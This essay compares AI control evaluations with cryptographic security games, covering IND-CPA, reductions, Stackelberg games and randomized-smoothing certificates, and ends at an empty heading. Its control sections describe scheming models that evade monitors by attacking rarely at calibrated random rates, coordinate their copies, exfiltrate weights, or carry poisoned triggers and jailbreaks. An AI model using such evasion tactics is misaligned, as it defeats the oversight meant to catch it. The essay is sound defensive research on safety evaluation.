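# AI control evaluations as adversarial security games

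## What is a security game in cryptography?

AI control is a branch of AI safety research that assumes a deployed model may be scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend while appearing to cooperate. Control researchers don't try to determine whether a particular model is scheming. They use control evaluations to test whether the deployment would stay safe if it were. A blue team designs the deployment protocol, which is the set of rules and safeguards under which the model works. A red team plays the hostile model and tries to cause harm despite those safeguards, and the protocol's score is the worst result the red team finds. A developer can use this score in a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

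Safety cases are harder to judge when every developer argues in a different form. Suppose two companies each report that their red team caused harm in one run out of a hundred. If only one red team knew how the monitoring worked, the two figures mean different things, and a reader may have to search the reports to discover this. A common format would require both companies to state what the attacker knew, what it could do and what counted as a win.

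A security game is a precisely specified contest between an adversary and a system. Cryptographers have used such games since the 1980s to define what it means for a system to be secure. In *On the Role of Definitions in and Beyond Cryptography*, Phillip Rogaway (2004) blames a good deal of unproductive discussion in his field on people talking without definitions. His evidence is only about cryptography, so whether AI safety would gain as much from precise definitions is an open question.

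### The IND-CPA game

The standard game for encryption is indistinguishability under chosen-plaintext attack, or IND-CPA. A plaintext is a message before encryption, and a ciphertext is the same message after encryption. An encryption scheme has three procedures, which generate a secret key, encrypt messages with it, and decrypt them.

It is hard to list everything an encryption scheme should hide, because even a partial leak can reveal the whole message. In *Security Models and Reasoning about Security*, Tate (2018) imagines a cipher that leaks only whether the plaintext, read as a number, is even or odd. If an army uses the cipher to send either "attack" or "retreat", and one word encodes as an odd number and the other as an even one, the leak reveals which order was sent. Forbidding such leaks one by one would never end, so the security game sets a single requirement instead. The adversary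 picks two messages, the system encrypts one of them, and the adversary should be unable to tell which.

Dziembowski, Fabiański and colleagues (2026) describe a security game in which a player interacts with one of two hidden systems, here called Left and Right, that accept the same queries.

1. The system draws a secret key at random and keeps it hidden.
2. The adversary submits a pair of messages (m₀, m₁) of equal length. Left always encrypts m₀ and Right always encrypts m₁. The adversary receives the ciphertext.
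3. The adversary submits as many further pairs as its limits allow, and may choose each one in the light of the ciphertexts it has already seen. The system never switches sides.
4. The adversary outputs 1 if it judges that it is facing Right, and 0 if it judges that it is facing Left.

The messages in a pair must have equal length because encryption does not try to hide length. A short message normally produces a shorter ciphertext than a long one.

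An adversary here is simply an algorithm, and its score is its advantage:

advantage = Pr[it outputs 1 when facing Right] − Pr[it outputs 1 when facing Left]

The subtraction removes credit for guessing. An adversary that always outputs 1 is correct every time it faces Right, but it has learned nothing, and its advantage is 1 − 1 = 0. One that flips a coin scores ½ − ½ = 0. An advantage of 1 means that the adversary always tells the two systems apart. O'Neill's lecture slides, *Foundations of Applied Cryptography*, show that if a coin toss picks the system, the advantage also equals twice the probability of a correct guess, minus one. Some authors use a different scale. Tate measures how far the winning probability lies from ½, so a perfect adversary scores ½.

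### Why deterministic encryption loses

Encryption is deterministic if a given message under a given key always becomes the same ciphertext, which is how most people picture encryption. Deterministic encryption is weak when there are few possible messages. In O'Neill's example, the messages are yes or no votes. An eavesdropper who knows that the first voter voted yes can learn the second vote by checking whether the two ciphertexts match.

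In the game, this observation gives the adversary an attack that works on any deterministic scheme. The adversary picks two different messages of the same length, m₀ and m₁, and first submits the pair (m₀, m₀). Both systems would return an encryption of m₀, so this query doesn't reveal which system is there, but it gives the adversary a ciphertext to compare against. The adversary then submits (m₀, m₁) and outputs 1 if the new ciphertext differs from the first, or 0 if they are equal.

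Left has now encrypted m₀ twice. A deterministic scheme gives the same ciphertext both times, so the adversary facing Left never outputs 1. Right has encrypted m₀ and then m₁. Those ciphertexts must differ, because otherwise the receiver could not tell the two messages apart, so the adversary facing Right always outputs 1. The adversary's advantage is therefore 1 − 0 = 1, the maximum, and it needs only two queries and one comparison to achieve this.

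The attack does not require finding the key, so it works even if recovering the key would take longer than the age of the universe. To prevent it, a scheme must make repeated encryptions of the same message look different, either by mixing in fresh random bits each time or by keeping a changing internal state such as a counter.

### The rules around the contest

A scheme is secure if every adversary within a stated limit on computing time and number of queries has only a small advantage. A single adversary within that limit that has a high advantage is enough to show that the scheme is insecure. The definition does not restrict the method of attack, so it covers attacks nobody has thought of. A designer therefore cannot prove a scheme secure just by trying many attacks and finding that they all fail.

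Without the resource limit, almost no scheme would count as secure, because an adversary with unlimited time can try every key. The definition allows a small advantage because even a fast adversary can guess the key by luck. For example, an adversary could guess a 128-bit key at random, test the guess on a sample encryption, and flip a coin if the guess was wrong. Its advantage would be about 2⁻¹²⁸, or 3 in 10³⁹, which is too small to be useful.

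Rogaway describes two ways to decide whether an adversary's advantage is small enough. The asymptotic approach lets the key length grow and requires that any adversary whose running time grows only polynomially has an advantage that shrinks faster than the reciprocal of any polynomial. The concrete approach, which he and Mihir Bellare popularized, gives a formula for the advantage in terms of the adversary's resources. It leaves the user of the scheme to decide what advantage is tolerable, rather than classifying the scheme as "secure" outright.

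The adversary knows the whole scheme except the key. August Kerckhoffs included a version of this rule among six requirements for military ciphers in 1883, when he wrote that the enemy should be able to steal the system without causing trouble. *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) gives the modern form, which is that a system's security must lie in the choice of key alone, and designers should treat everything else as public knowledge. Any secret is a possible point of failure, so a system should have few secrets, and they should be easy to replace. A user can change a key in a moment, but replacing an algorithm may mean updating millions of devices.

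The game builds Kerckhoffs's principle into its order of events. The designer fixes the scheme first, and the security claim then covers every adversary, including programs that contain a full copy of the scheme's code. The system draws a random key last, when play begins, so no adversary can have it built in.

The adversary in the game chooses the messages, which real eavesdroppers mostly cannot do. Tate justifies this extra power by arguing that a scheme that withstands the stronger attacker also withstands weaker ones, so the designer need not guess which kind will attack.

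An encryption scheme can meet the security requirement without being usable. If it encrypts every message as the same string of zeros, Left and Right behave identically and every adversary has an advantage of exactly 0, but the rightful receiver cannot read anything. A separate correctness requirement rules this out: for every key the scheme can generate and every message it accepts, decrypting the ciphertext must return the original message. Rogaway recommends this separation as a general rule, with authors first saying what kind of object they are discussing and only then measuring how good it is.

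### Reductions and hardness assumptions

Testing cannot establish a claim about every adversary, so cryptographers use a reduction, a proof that any successful attack on a system could be turned into a solution to a problem believed to be hard. The security claim then depends on a hardness assumption, the unproven belief that the problem cannot be solved with feasible effort. *Formalization of Security* (Barthe, 2026) gives the usual form of a reduction. For every adversary A against the scheme, there is a solver B for the hard problem such that A's chance of winning is at most B's chance plus a small error, and B takes little more time than A. B generally runs A as a subroutine. These proofs often proceed by game hops, small changes from one game to the next that alter the adversary's chance of winning by a bounded amount.

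A case with numbers makes the bargain clearer. Counter mode is a widely known way of encrypting long messages with a block cipher, a keyed function that scrambles blocks of a fixed size. In its randomized version the sender picks a random starting number, runs the cipher on the numbers that follow, and combines the outputs with the message bit by bit. The random start defeats the attack on deterministic encryption. O'Neill presents the theorem that covers the remaining attacks. If A has σ blocks encrypted in total and the cipher works on blocks of n bits, then

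advantage of A ≤ 2 × (advantage of B) + σ²/2ⁿ

where B plays a different game, in which it must tell the block cipher apart from a truly random function.

With the common cipher AES, n is 128. After 2⁴⁰ blocks, roughly 17.6 terabytes of data, the last term is 2⁻⁴⁸, which is negligible for most purposes. If someone found an adversary with an advantage of 0.1 at that volume, they could use it to build a B that distinguishes AES from a random function with an advantage of almost 0.05, which cryptographers believe no feasible program can do. At 2⁶⁴ blocks the last term reaches 1, and the bound no longer guarantees anything. The scheme itself becomes insecure at around that volume, because two messages are likely to share a starting number, which an adversary can exploit however good the cipher is.

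Tate explains why it is so difficult to do without the assumption. The one-time pad needs no assumption, but its key must be as long as all the data it protects. For ordinary ciphers, an unconditional proof of security would also prove that P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems have solutions a computer can check quickly but cannot find quickly. Finding a key is a search of this type, because anyone can test a candidate key on a few sample encryptions.

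### Defining security before claiming it

Rogaway writes that before 1982, cryptography consisted of schemes and attacks, and the only reason to trust a scheme was that clever people had failed to break it. He dates the change to *Probabilistic Encryption & How To Play Mental Poker Keeping Secret All Partial Information*, by two Berkeley graduate students, Goldwasser and Micali (1982), though he concedes that this simplifies the history and that others were working along similar lines.

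The public-key ciphers of the day relied on functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse without a secret. Goldwasser and Micali saw two weaknesses in this approach. A function may be hard to reverse on random inputs but easy on structured ones, such as English sentences. It may also hide the full message but still leak facts about it. The second weakness matters in the mental poker of the title, a card game played over the telephone, because the game is spoiled if a player can tell a card's suit from its encryption. A critic had already found that an earlier scheme leaked one bit of information about the cards.

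*Probabilistic Encryption* (Goldwasser and Micali, 1984) contains the ancestor of the IND-CPA game. Under its definition, a scheme is secure if no feasible program can find two messages whose encryptions another feasible program can tell apart. Because anybody can encrypt in a public-key scheme, the adversary needs no queries to obtain sample ciphertexts. The paper also defines semantic security, which is closer to what people mean by secrecy. It requires that whatever an eavesdropper can efficiently compute about a message from its ciphertext, he could also compute without it. Goldwasser and Micali proved that their two-message definition implies semantic security. As Tate notes, the two notions are equivalent for chosen-plaintext attacks, so cryptographers can work with the less intuitive game and still claim semantic security.

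They then built a scheme to satisfy the definition. The receiver publishes a number n, the product of two secret primes, along with a number y that is not a square modulo n. To send a 0, the sender picks a random number and transmits its square modulo n. To send a 1, the sender multiplies the square by y before transmitting it. The receiver, who knows the primes, can quickly tell squares from non-squares, and the hardness assumption is that nobody else can. The scheme is inefficient because each bit of the message becomes a number about as long as n.

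Their reduction starts with a program that can tell encryptions of one message from encryptions of another, in the sense that it outputs 1 noticeably more often for one of them. The first message can be turned into the second by changing one bit at a time. Because the program's rate of outputting 1 changes over the whole sequence, it must change between some pair of neighbouring messages, which differ in a single bit. To test whether a number is a square, one puts it in the position of that bit and encrypts the shared bits normally. The result is a valid encryption of one neighbour if the number is a square and of the other if it is not, so the program's output gives a better-than-even guess about whether the number is a square. Any such program would therefore refute the hardness assumption. However, the edge over guessing shrinks in proportion to the length of the message.

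Barthe credits the pair with the model behind the overwhelming majority of modern cryptographic proofs. Rogaway estimates that by 2004, about half the papers at the leading cryptography conferences followed the pattern of definition, protocol and proof.

Rogaway also argues that definitions are useful because they help people find attacks. His example is authenticated encryption, which protects a message against both reading and tampering. Engineers had wanted it for decades and assumed that they could simply combine a cipher with a tamper check. Nobody published a definition until about 2000, and it then became clear that some ways of combining the two fail. When the US National Security Agency later released its own efficient scheme, Rogaway broke it in less than a day, and another team broke it just as quickly. Rogaway, who is an interested party, credits the definition for both breaks,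 because anyone who understood what the scheme had to achieve could see that it didn't achieve it.

A security definition can itself be wrong. In 1995 Bellare and Rogaway published one for protocols that distribute temporary keys. The adversary in their game had to tell a real key from a random one, and they required this test to be its last move. Charles Rackoff found an example showing that the definition was too weak to guarantee security for some applications that would later use the key. Removing the restriction fixed the problem. The mistake could be traced to a single line because the rule was written down, but two specialists had still published it, and Rogaway expects most first attempts at complicated definitions to contain similar mistakes.

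He thinks a definition can be useful even when there are no theorems to prove about it, which would matter to any field whose systems are too messy for proof. He ends his essay by guessing that definitions could do for other parts of computer science what they did for cryptography, though he says he has no particular evidence for this.

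## What does a control evaluation borrow from the security game, and what does it change?

A control evaluation has the same order of play as a security game in cryptography. The defender commits to a design, then an attacker who has studied the design tries to beat it. Redwood Research, a nonprofit, introduced AI control as a research direction, and its essay *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled* describes the procedure in prose. The procedure can be written as a game with four steps.

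1. The blue team fixes a deployment protocol, P.
2. The red team studies P and chooses a policy, π, for the untrusted model, meaning the model that may be scheming. A policy is a rule for how the model responds to each input, and it may involve chance.
3. The evaluators run P on a series of tasks, with a model that follows π standing in for the untrusted model.
4. They record whether an unacceptable outcome occurs.

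The protocol's safety against a single policy is a probability:

safety(P, π) = Pr[no unacceptable outcome when P runs with π]

Its worst-case safety is the lowest value that any policy produces:

worst-case safety(P) = min over π in Π of safety(P, π)

Here Π is the set of policies that the untrusted model could carry out. Suppose Π contained only three policies, and the protocol's safety against them were 0.99, 0.97 and 0.80. A hostile model would pick the third, so the protocol's worst-case safety would be 0.80. The average, 0.92, would be the right figure if the model picked a policy at random. A real red team can try only some of the policies in Π, so the minimum it finds may be higher than the true one. Redwood Research guesses that when an evaluation estimates the chance of catastrophe at below 1%, the real chance, if the model is scheming, is more like 5% to 20%.

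| Part of the game | IND-CPA | Control evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| First move | The designer fixes an encryption scheme | The blue team fixes a deployment protocol |
| What the attacker knows | The whole scheme except the key | The whole protocol except its random choices and the particular test inputs |
| Attacker's move | Submitting pairs of messages | Choosing a policy for the untrusted model |
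| Win for the attacker | Telling Left from Right | An unacceptable outcome before anyone catches the model |
| Score | Advantage over guessing | Probability of no unacceptable outcome |
| Attackers covered | Every algorithm within a limit on time and queries | Every policy the untrusted model could carry out |
| Separate requirement | Correct decryption | Usefulness |

As in IND-CPA, the claim depends on the most successful attacker, so a single harmful policy is enough to ruin a protocol's worst-case safety.

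### What counts as a win

In IND-CPA the adversary wins in the same way against every encryption scheme, but a developer who runs a control evaluation has to decide which outcomes are unacceptable in a particular deployment. Redwood Research gives the examples of a model hacking the company's datacentre or smuggling out its own weights. Evaluators can't let a red team actually do these things, so they often substitute harmless tasks that require similar skills. Redwood Research's *BashArena and Control Setting Design* distinguishes main tasks, the model's assigned work, from side tasks, which represent security failures that a malicious model might cause. The attacker wins by completing a side task. Conclusions about real harm therefore depend on the side tasks being a fair substitute for it.

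Cryptographic games simplify the world too. In *The Basics of Provable Security*, Rosulek (2019) notes that the adversary can only send queries and read the replies, whereas a real attacker might also time the replies or look into the computer's memory. A proof covers those channels only if the game includes them. Because a control evaluation can use the system the developer plans to deploy, its red team may find a route to harm that the blue team never thought to write down. The drawback is that, unlike with IND-CPA, a referee can't get a full list of the attacker's moves from the definition.

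The control game also ends when somebody catches the model. Redwood Research counts this as a win for the defenders if it happens before a catastrophe. IND-CPA has no equivalent, so its adversary can make suspicious queries up to its limit without penalty.

The rule that detection ends the game has a large effect on the score. Suppose each attempt at harm has a 1% chance of succeeding and a 9% chance of being detected, and otherwise changes nothing. If the model keeps trying, it will succeed before it is detected in 1 case out of 10, so safety against this policy is 90%. If detection did not end the game, the model would eventually succeed, and safety would fall towards zero.

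The value of the 90% figure depends on how the company responds to catching the model. Redwood argues that catching a model in the act would make the problem obvious, and therefore make a shutdown far more likely. The game doesn't test this prediction about how people would react.

### Usefulness as a second score

A blue team can achieve perfect worst-case safety by never using the model. Cryptographers have the same problem with the scheme that encrypts every message as zeros, and they solve it with the correctness requirement. Rosulek classifies a definition as a security property if it involves an adversary and as a correctness property if it doesn't. He also gives the opposite example, a scheme that sends each message unencrypted, which meets the correctness requirement perfectly but hides nothing. The counterpart in AI control is deploying a model with no safeguards.

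To measure usefulness, evaluators run the protocol again with an honest policy in place of the hostile one:

usefulness(P) = average performance on the main tasks when P runs with an honest policy

The safety and usefulness tests must use the same protocol, P. If P could detect which score was being measured, it could apply strict safeguards in the safety test and lax ones in the usefulness test, and neither score would apply to the real deployment.

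An encryption scheme can't be partly correct. Correctness is also separate enough from security that Bellare and Rogaway sometimes analyse the security of schemes that don't decrypt properly, although nobody could use such a scheme.

Usefulness comes in degrees, and a blue team may have to give up some of it to gain safety. For example, one protocol might have a worst-case safety of 0.99 and keep 60% of the model's unrestricted performance, while another has 0.95 and keeps 90%. The choice between them depends on how bad the unacceptable outcome would be and how much the work is worth, and the evaluation can't determine either. In the concrete approach to cryptography, the user faces a similar choice.

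### The limit on the attacker

Like IND-CPA, the control game needs a limit on the attacker. If π could be any policy, the red team could choose one that always happened to produce the most damaging output the safeguards would miss, and hardly any useful deployment would pass.

The control game limits the attacker's skill. Redwood Research's *Thoughts on the conservative assumptions in AI control* separates making a plan from carrying it out. The red team may spend a long time on the plan and revise it after failures, but the model has to produce the harmful actions itself. Evaluators then count how often it succeeds, so the existence of a successful attack doesn't by itself set safety to zero. Redwood Research also suggests limiting the written plan, perhaps to about 4,000 words, so that following it still takes considerable ability.

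A cryptographer can state the adversary's limit in advance as a number of operations and queries. The limit on Π is whatever the untrusted model can do, and evaluators have to discover it through elicitation, which is prompting or further training the model to bring out its full ability. The argument in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) therefore holds only if the red team is better at defeating safeguards than the model it stands in for.

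### Trusted and untrusted models

A protocol may involve several models, and the developer must decide which of them the red team can replace. Trusted models, which the developer is confident are not scheming, behave in the evaluation as they normally would. The red team controls the rest.

The only way Redwood Research knows to rule out scheming with confidence, short of a scientific breakthrough, is to show that a model is too weak to scheme. The essay counts GPT-4, a leading model when it appeared, as too weak. Any model that does well enough on tests of the relevant abilities is untrusted by default. Ideally, a developer would assign a probability to each possible combination of scheming models and weigh the results accordingly. Redwood sees no principled way to choose those probabilities, so it assumes instead that every model that could plausibly be scheming is scheming.

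Similarly, companies that take security seriously can't make sure that no employee is working for someone else, so they try to stay secure even if a few are.

The resulting score describes what would happen if the untrusted models were scheming. To estimate the overall risk, Redwood Research would multiply the chance of disaster given scheming by a best guess at the chance of scheming. If these were 5% and 20%, the overall risk would be 1%. Cryptographers leave out the second factor because they assume that an attacker exists.

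Sorting models into trusted and untrusted is a weak point in the comparison with cryptography. The rules of IND-CPA specify which part of the game belongs to the adversary, but in a control evaluation somebody has to judge which models to trust. Redwood Research calls this judgement "very methodologically messy" and doubts that the idea of a trusted model will be robust enough to use when control is important. In *AI Control*, it also expects trustworthiness to become harder to verify as models get better at strategic reasoning and at recognising tests. The page gives this as a reason to limit the harm that untrustworthy models could do, but it is also a reason to expect fewer capable models in the trusted group.

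### What the red team may know

The evaluations Redwood Research describes assume that the hostile model knows exactly which safeguards are in place and a good deal about the tasks it will receive. They also assume that the model consistently tries to defeat the safeguards, can plan without leaving a visible trace, can coordinate all its copies, and can act at random with precise odds, such as attacking on one task in 10,000.

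Redwood compares these assumptions with Kerckhoffs's principle. It quotes the computer scientist Steven Bellovin, who heard from a former US National Security Agency official that designers there assumed the first unit of any new device went to the Kremlin. The comparison is imperfect, because an AI company may have much more control over what its models learn than the United States had over what reached Moscow. Still, a model could learn about its safeguards from news reports and published research in its training data. Its developer may also teach it about the company's software so that it can do its job, and it may notice some safeguards in operation.

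The red team isn't shown the inputs the evaluation will use. If it were, it could prepare a harmful answer to each one and have the model recite them, which would test the red team's skill instead of the model's. The red team also can't know how the protocol's random choices will turn out. These unknowns serve as the key does in an encryption scheme, because they are determined at random only after the attacker has committed to a strategy. Unlike a key, however, a test input doesn't stay secret, because the model has to read it to respond.

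### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

Redwood Research accepts that a scheming model might lack many of these abilities, and thinks the earliest catastrophic risks could plausibly come from less competent and less coherent models. It defends the assumptions partly because they err on the side of safety, which is also Tate's reason for letting the IND-CPA adversary choose the messages.

The other reason to assume that a model can coordinate with its copies and attack with a precise probability is that these abilities are hard to test for. Training the model to show them in a test may teach it the skill. If developers could base their safety arguments on a model's lack of such abilities, some might deliberately mislead regulators, and others might run several weak experiments and report the one that happened to look safe. An evaluation that grants the attacker all these abilities removes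 that opportunity.

This pessimism has drawbacks. Some cheap safeguards probably work well against less capable schemers but get little or no credit in a test that assumes the strongest kind. The assumed attacker can also be unrealistically sophisticated. In one case Redwood Research describes, researchers needed a complicated numerical routine on graphics processors to calculate how often a hostile model should attack. No model could plausibly do this calculation in its own reasoning, but the researchers had no equally principled way to guess what a scheming model would do instead.

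The essay's author thinks about half of control research should make these assumptions, but had become less enthusiastic about them over the previous year, mainly because AI companies seemed unlikely to produce safety cases that outsiders could follow. The assumptions make safety arguments easier to check, which is much less useful if nobody plans to submit one for checking.

### Harm without scheming

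The formula for worst-case safety doesn't depend on scheming. A model might pass its tests and then cause harm for other reasons. Someone could have tampered with its training data so that a certain phrase sets off harmful behaviour, or a user could find a jailbreak, a prompt that gets past the model's safety training. The model might also misbehave so rarely that testing misses it. If it causes harm on one task in a million, it has about a 99% chance of causing no harm in a test of 10,000 tasks. Over 100 million tasks in deployment, it would cause harm about 100 times.

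A wider version of the control game would cover these cases by counting a model as "trusted" only if its behaviour in the evaluation were representative of its behaviour in deployment, in every respect that matters for safety. The red team would replace every other model.

The set Π would then depend on the threat. A person who poisons the training data can teach the model a well-designed attack in advance, whereas a model's rare accidental failures follow no plan. The simplest approach is to let the red team train the model however it likes, which amounts to assuming that the model is scheming, poisoned and jailbroken at once. If a protocol fails under that assumption, the developer could assess each threat separately.

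Redwood Research agrees that control could help against poisoned data and deliberate misuse, but expects developers to find easier ways of dealing with them. The argument for easier methods is most convincing for rare accidents, because a model that fails by accident doesn't search for gaps in the safeguards, whereas someone who poisons its training data might.

### A guard with two doors

The attacker may know the defender's procedure but must not know how its random choices turn out. Suppose a building has two doors and one guard, who can watch only one of them. If the guard always watches the left door and the intruder knows it, the intruder always enters on the right and is never stopped. If the guard instead tosses a coin each night to pick a door, and the intruder has to choose without seeing the result, the guard stops half of all attempts on average, whichever door the intruder prefers.

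More generally, suppose the guard watches the left door with probability p. An intruder who knows p picks the door less likely to be watched, so the guard stops a share of attempts equal to the smaller of p and 1 − p. This share is largest when p is ½. Knowing that the guard flips a fair coin doesn't help the intruder do better than this, but if he can see which door the guard is watching before he chooses, the guard stops no attempts. In the notation of the control game, the guard's rule is P, the intruder's choice of door is π, and the best worst-case safety any rule can achieve is ½.

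Game theorists call this kind of contest a Stackelberg game. A leader commits to a strategy, and a follower observes it and responds. In a Stackelberg security game, the leader is a defender with too few guards or inspectors to protect everything. This second meaning of "security game" comes from research on allocating scarce resources. Tsai, Yin and colleagues write that predictable placement of guards creates serious vulnerabilities, and describe the use of these games at Los Angeles International Airport.

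Kim, Choo and colleagues (2026) give the standard definition of a security game in *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation*. Each side has two payoffs for each target, one if the attacker strikes it while it is protected and one if it is unprotected. The defender spreads protection across the targets, usually at random, and the attacker learns the probabilities and strikes the target with the highest expected payoff for itself.

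An even coin toss is no longer the best choice when the targets differ in value. Suppose the intruder could steal $3,000 through the left door but only $1,000 through the right. If the guard tosses a fair coin, the intruder always goes left, and the expected loss is $1,500. If the guard instead watches the left door three nights out of four, the expected loss is $750 at either door, which is the lowest the guard can guarantee.

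A defender may not know whether the attacker has observed the defender's strategy. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) shows that in a broad class of these games, the defender can use the same strategy either way. If any patrol that can cover a group of targets can also cover any subset of them, the defender's best strategy against an attacker who observes it is also a Nash equilibrium strategy, so it remains a sound choice when both sides move at once.

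This result assumes a rational attacker, but real people can be easier to predict. The same paper cites experiments by Pita, Jain and colleagues, in which human attackers had only limited observations of the defender's strategy. The best defence accounted for a known bias in how people estimate probabilities. Control researchers have no comparable record of the mistakes that scheming models make, so relaxing the worst-case assumption in the same way would be risky.

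Kim and colleagues propose three uses for Stackelberg security games in AI oversight. During training, the games could help an organisation decide which human feedback to recheck for tampering. Before release, they could help it divide its reviewers among fields such as medicine and coding. After release, they could help it assign models to tasks. Kim and colleagues say that such games have saved the US government more than $100 million in physical security, but they report no experiments on AI oversight. One of the four authors, Milind Tambe, also worked on the Los Angeles system.

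The attacker in this proposal is often a person, such as a paid annotator who corrupts the feedback. Kim and colleagues deliberately focus on people and institutions instead of treating the model as an agent. They also use the attacker to represent worst-case failures that nobody intends, which brings their approach closer to the wider version of the control game.

Airport police have a fixed list of terminals, so they can estimate the damage from an attack on each one and compute a patrol schedule. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that language models perform an open-ended range of tasks, with failures that may be subtle or delayed, so defenders would have to learn the payoffs while the system was in use. Control evaluators similarly can't list every policy in Π, the set of policies a capable model could follow, so the red team has to search for the worst one.

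## What does a worst-case safety score establish?

A red team can miss the worst strategy, which makes the protocol look safer than it is. Suppose a hostile model has five strategies, and the protocol's true safety against them is 0.99, 0.97, 0.94, 0.90 and 0.60. Its worst-case safety is 0.60. A red team that tries only the first four reports 0.90. Its four measurements are correct, but the model can cause harm four times as often as the report suggests.

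Missed strategies always push the score in the same direction. If T is the set of strategies the red team tried, and the untrusted model could carry out all of them, then

min over π in T of safety(P, π) ≥ min over π in Π of safety(P, π)

When a red team tries another strategy, the lowest safety score it has found can only fall or stay the same. A red team whose lowest score is 0.90 has therefore shown that the protocol is *at most* 90% safe, but a safety case needs to show that it is *at least* 90% safe.

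In cryptography, a reduction proves that a scheme is at least as hard to break as some other problem is to solve. A control evaluation has no such proof, so its score is a lower bound on safety only if the red team's best attack is at least as strong as the model's, and evaluators need separate evidence for that. They can show that a protocol is unsafe without this assumption. If the red team finds a strategy that the model could carry out and that succeeds 40% of the time, the protocol is unsafe, however weak the red team was.

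### How many runs are enough?

The example assumed the evaluators knew the protocol's exact safety against each strategy. In practice, they estimate it from a limited number of runs. Suppose they run one strategy 300 times and it never succeeds. If its true success rate were 1%, the chance of 300 failures would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. The evaluators can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%.

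More generally, if evaluators accept a probability α of being wrong, n clean runs support a safety of at least α^(1/n). *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) uses the same formula for image classifiers. At 95% confidence, n clean runs rule out failure rates above roughly 3/n, so showing that a strategy succeeds less than once in 10,000 attempts takes about 30,000 clean runs.

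Such low rates matter because a deployed model may get many chances. If each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding and nobody catches the model, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. To keep that chance below 1%, each attempt's chance of success would have to be no more than about 1 in 10,000.

These calculations assume independent runs. Three hundred slight variations on one coding task give less information than 300 different tasks, because a monitor that handles one variation well will probably handle the others well too. Attempts in deployment may also be linked, because copies of a model that all exploit the same gap in the safeguards may all succeed or all fail together.

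Confidence also weakens as the number of strategies grows. Suppose the red team fixes 20 strategies in advance and runs each 300 times without a success. For any one strategy, the evaluators can rule out a success rate above 1% with 95% confidence. To be 95% confident about all 20 at once, they can allow each a 0.25% chance of error, so they can rule out only success rates above about 2%. This gives a lower bound on the protocol's safety against those 20 strategies, but not against others.

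### Picking the lowest score

Random variation can also make a protocol look less safe than it is. Suppose a red team tries 20 strategies, with 100 runs each, and the protocol's true safety is 0.95 against every one of them. The estimates will scatter around 0.95, typically by about two percentage points. The lowest estimate, which the red team reports, will be about 0.906 on average, and in 44% of such evaluations it will be 0.90 or lower. The strategy that produced it is no more effective than the others and just had a lucky set of runs. Because noise can pull the reported minimum below the true one, the evaluators can't yet treat the reported minimum even as an upper limit on the protocol's safety.

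The remedy is to use the first runs only to choose a strategy, then estimate its success rate from fresh runs. The luck that got the strategy chosen doesn't carry over, so the second estimate averages 0.95. Cohen and colleagues divide their samples this way, using 100 to guess which label a classifier outputs most often and 100,000 new ones to measure how often it outputs that label.

Developers can make the same mistake in the more dangerous direction. If a blue team tests 20 versions of a protocol, all with a true safety of 0.95, runs each one 100 times, and publishes the best score, that score will average about 0.986. Fresh runs of the chosen version correct this too, but they can't make up for a strategy that nobody tried. In the opening example, no number of extra runs against the first four strategies would reveal the fifth.

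### Certificates that give a lower bound

Research on image classifiers offers an example of a guarantee that covers attacks nobody has tried. An attacker can often make a classifier mislabel a photograph by changing its pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers proposed many defences and tested them against known attacks, but stronger attacks later broke many of them. Cohen and colleagues point out that when such a defence survives a test, we can conclude only that a specific attack failed.

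A certificate guarantees that changing a given image by less than a stated amount will not alter the classifier's answer. Cohen and colleagues produce certificates using randomized smoothing, which earlier researchers had proposed with weaker guarantees.

1. Make many copies of the image and add random noise to each, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ.
2. Run an ordinary classifier on every copy, and answer with the label it gives most often.
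3. From the counts, compute a lower bound p on the probability that the classifier gives this label to a noisy copy. If p is above ½, no change to the image smaller than R can alter the answer, where

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a bell curve, in standard deviations above the mean, that has a share p of the curve's area below it. If σ is 0.5 and p is 0.977, then Φ⁻¹(p) is 2 and R is 1.0. A change of that size could move one pixel across its full range of 255 brightness levels, or shift 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each.

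The proof doesn't require searching for attacks. Changing the image shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies, and the new cloud overlaps the old one. Among all classifiers that give the label with probability p on the old cloud, Cohen and colleagues find the one that gives it least often on the new cloud. Its boundary is a flat plane at right angles to the change. Even this classifier gives the label to most of the new cloud as long as the change is smaller than R, so the guarantee holds for any classifier and any direction of attack.

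The best smoothed classifier for changes of size 0.5 was certifiably correct on 49% of 500 photographs from ImageNet, a large standard collection, and its ordinary accuracy was 67%. For changes of size 3.0, the best certified figure fell to 12%. Each certificate had at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong. Cohen and colleagues also attacked an undefended network and describe its accuracy under attack as an *upper* bound on its robustness. A certificate and an attack for the same system together show that its true robustness lies between the two figures, but a control evaluation supplies only the attack.

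The guarantee depends on having a precise limit on the attacker. Randomized smoothing, for example, covers only changes up to a certain size. A similar but much weaker guarantee is available in AI control. If two policies behave differently in at most 1% of runs, the protocol's safety against them can differ by at most 0.01, so testing one gives a bound for the other. But a scheming model has no reason to stay close to a policy the red team has tested.

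*An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes later research on smoothing, including certificates for regions of other shapes and a series of negative results that show the method's limits. Smoothing is also harder to apply to language models, because text is made of discrete symbols and Gaussian noise can't be added to a word. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) gives this as one reason the method used for images doesn't carry over to text, and proposes randomly removing parts of the input instead.

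SmoothLLM, an earlier defence for language models, randomly alters characters in a prompt and combines the model's responses. Its certificate assumes that a malicious prompt always fails once a certain number of its characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) reports that this rarely holds in practice, because the success rate falls gradually instead of dropping to zero. The paper's replacement certificate allows for a small remaining chance of success, estimated from known attacks. This is more realistic, but the success rate of a new kind of attack might not fall in the same way.

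### Estimating failures too rare to observe

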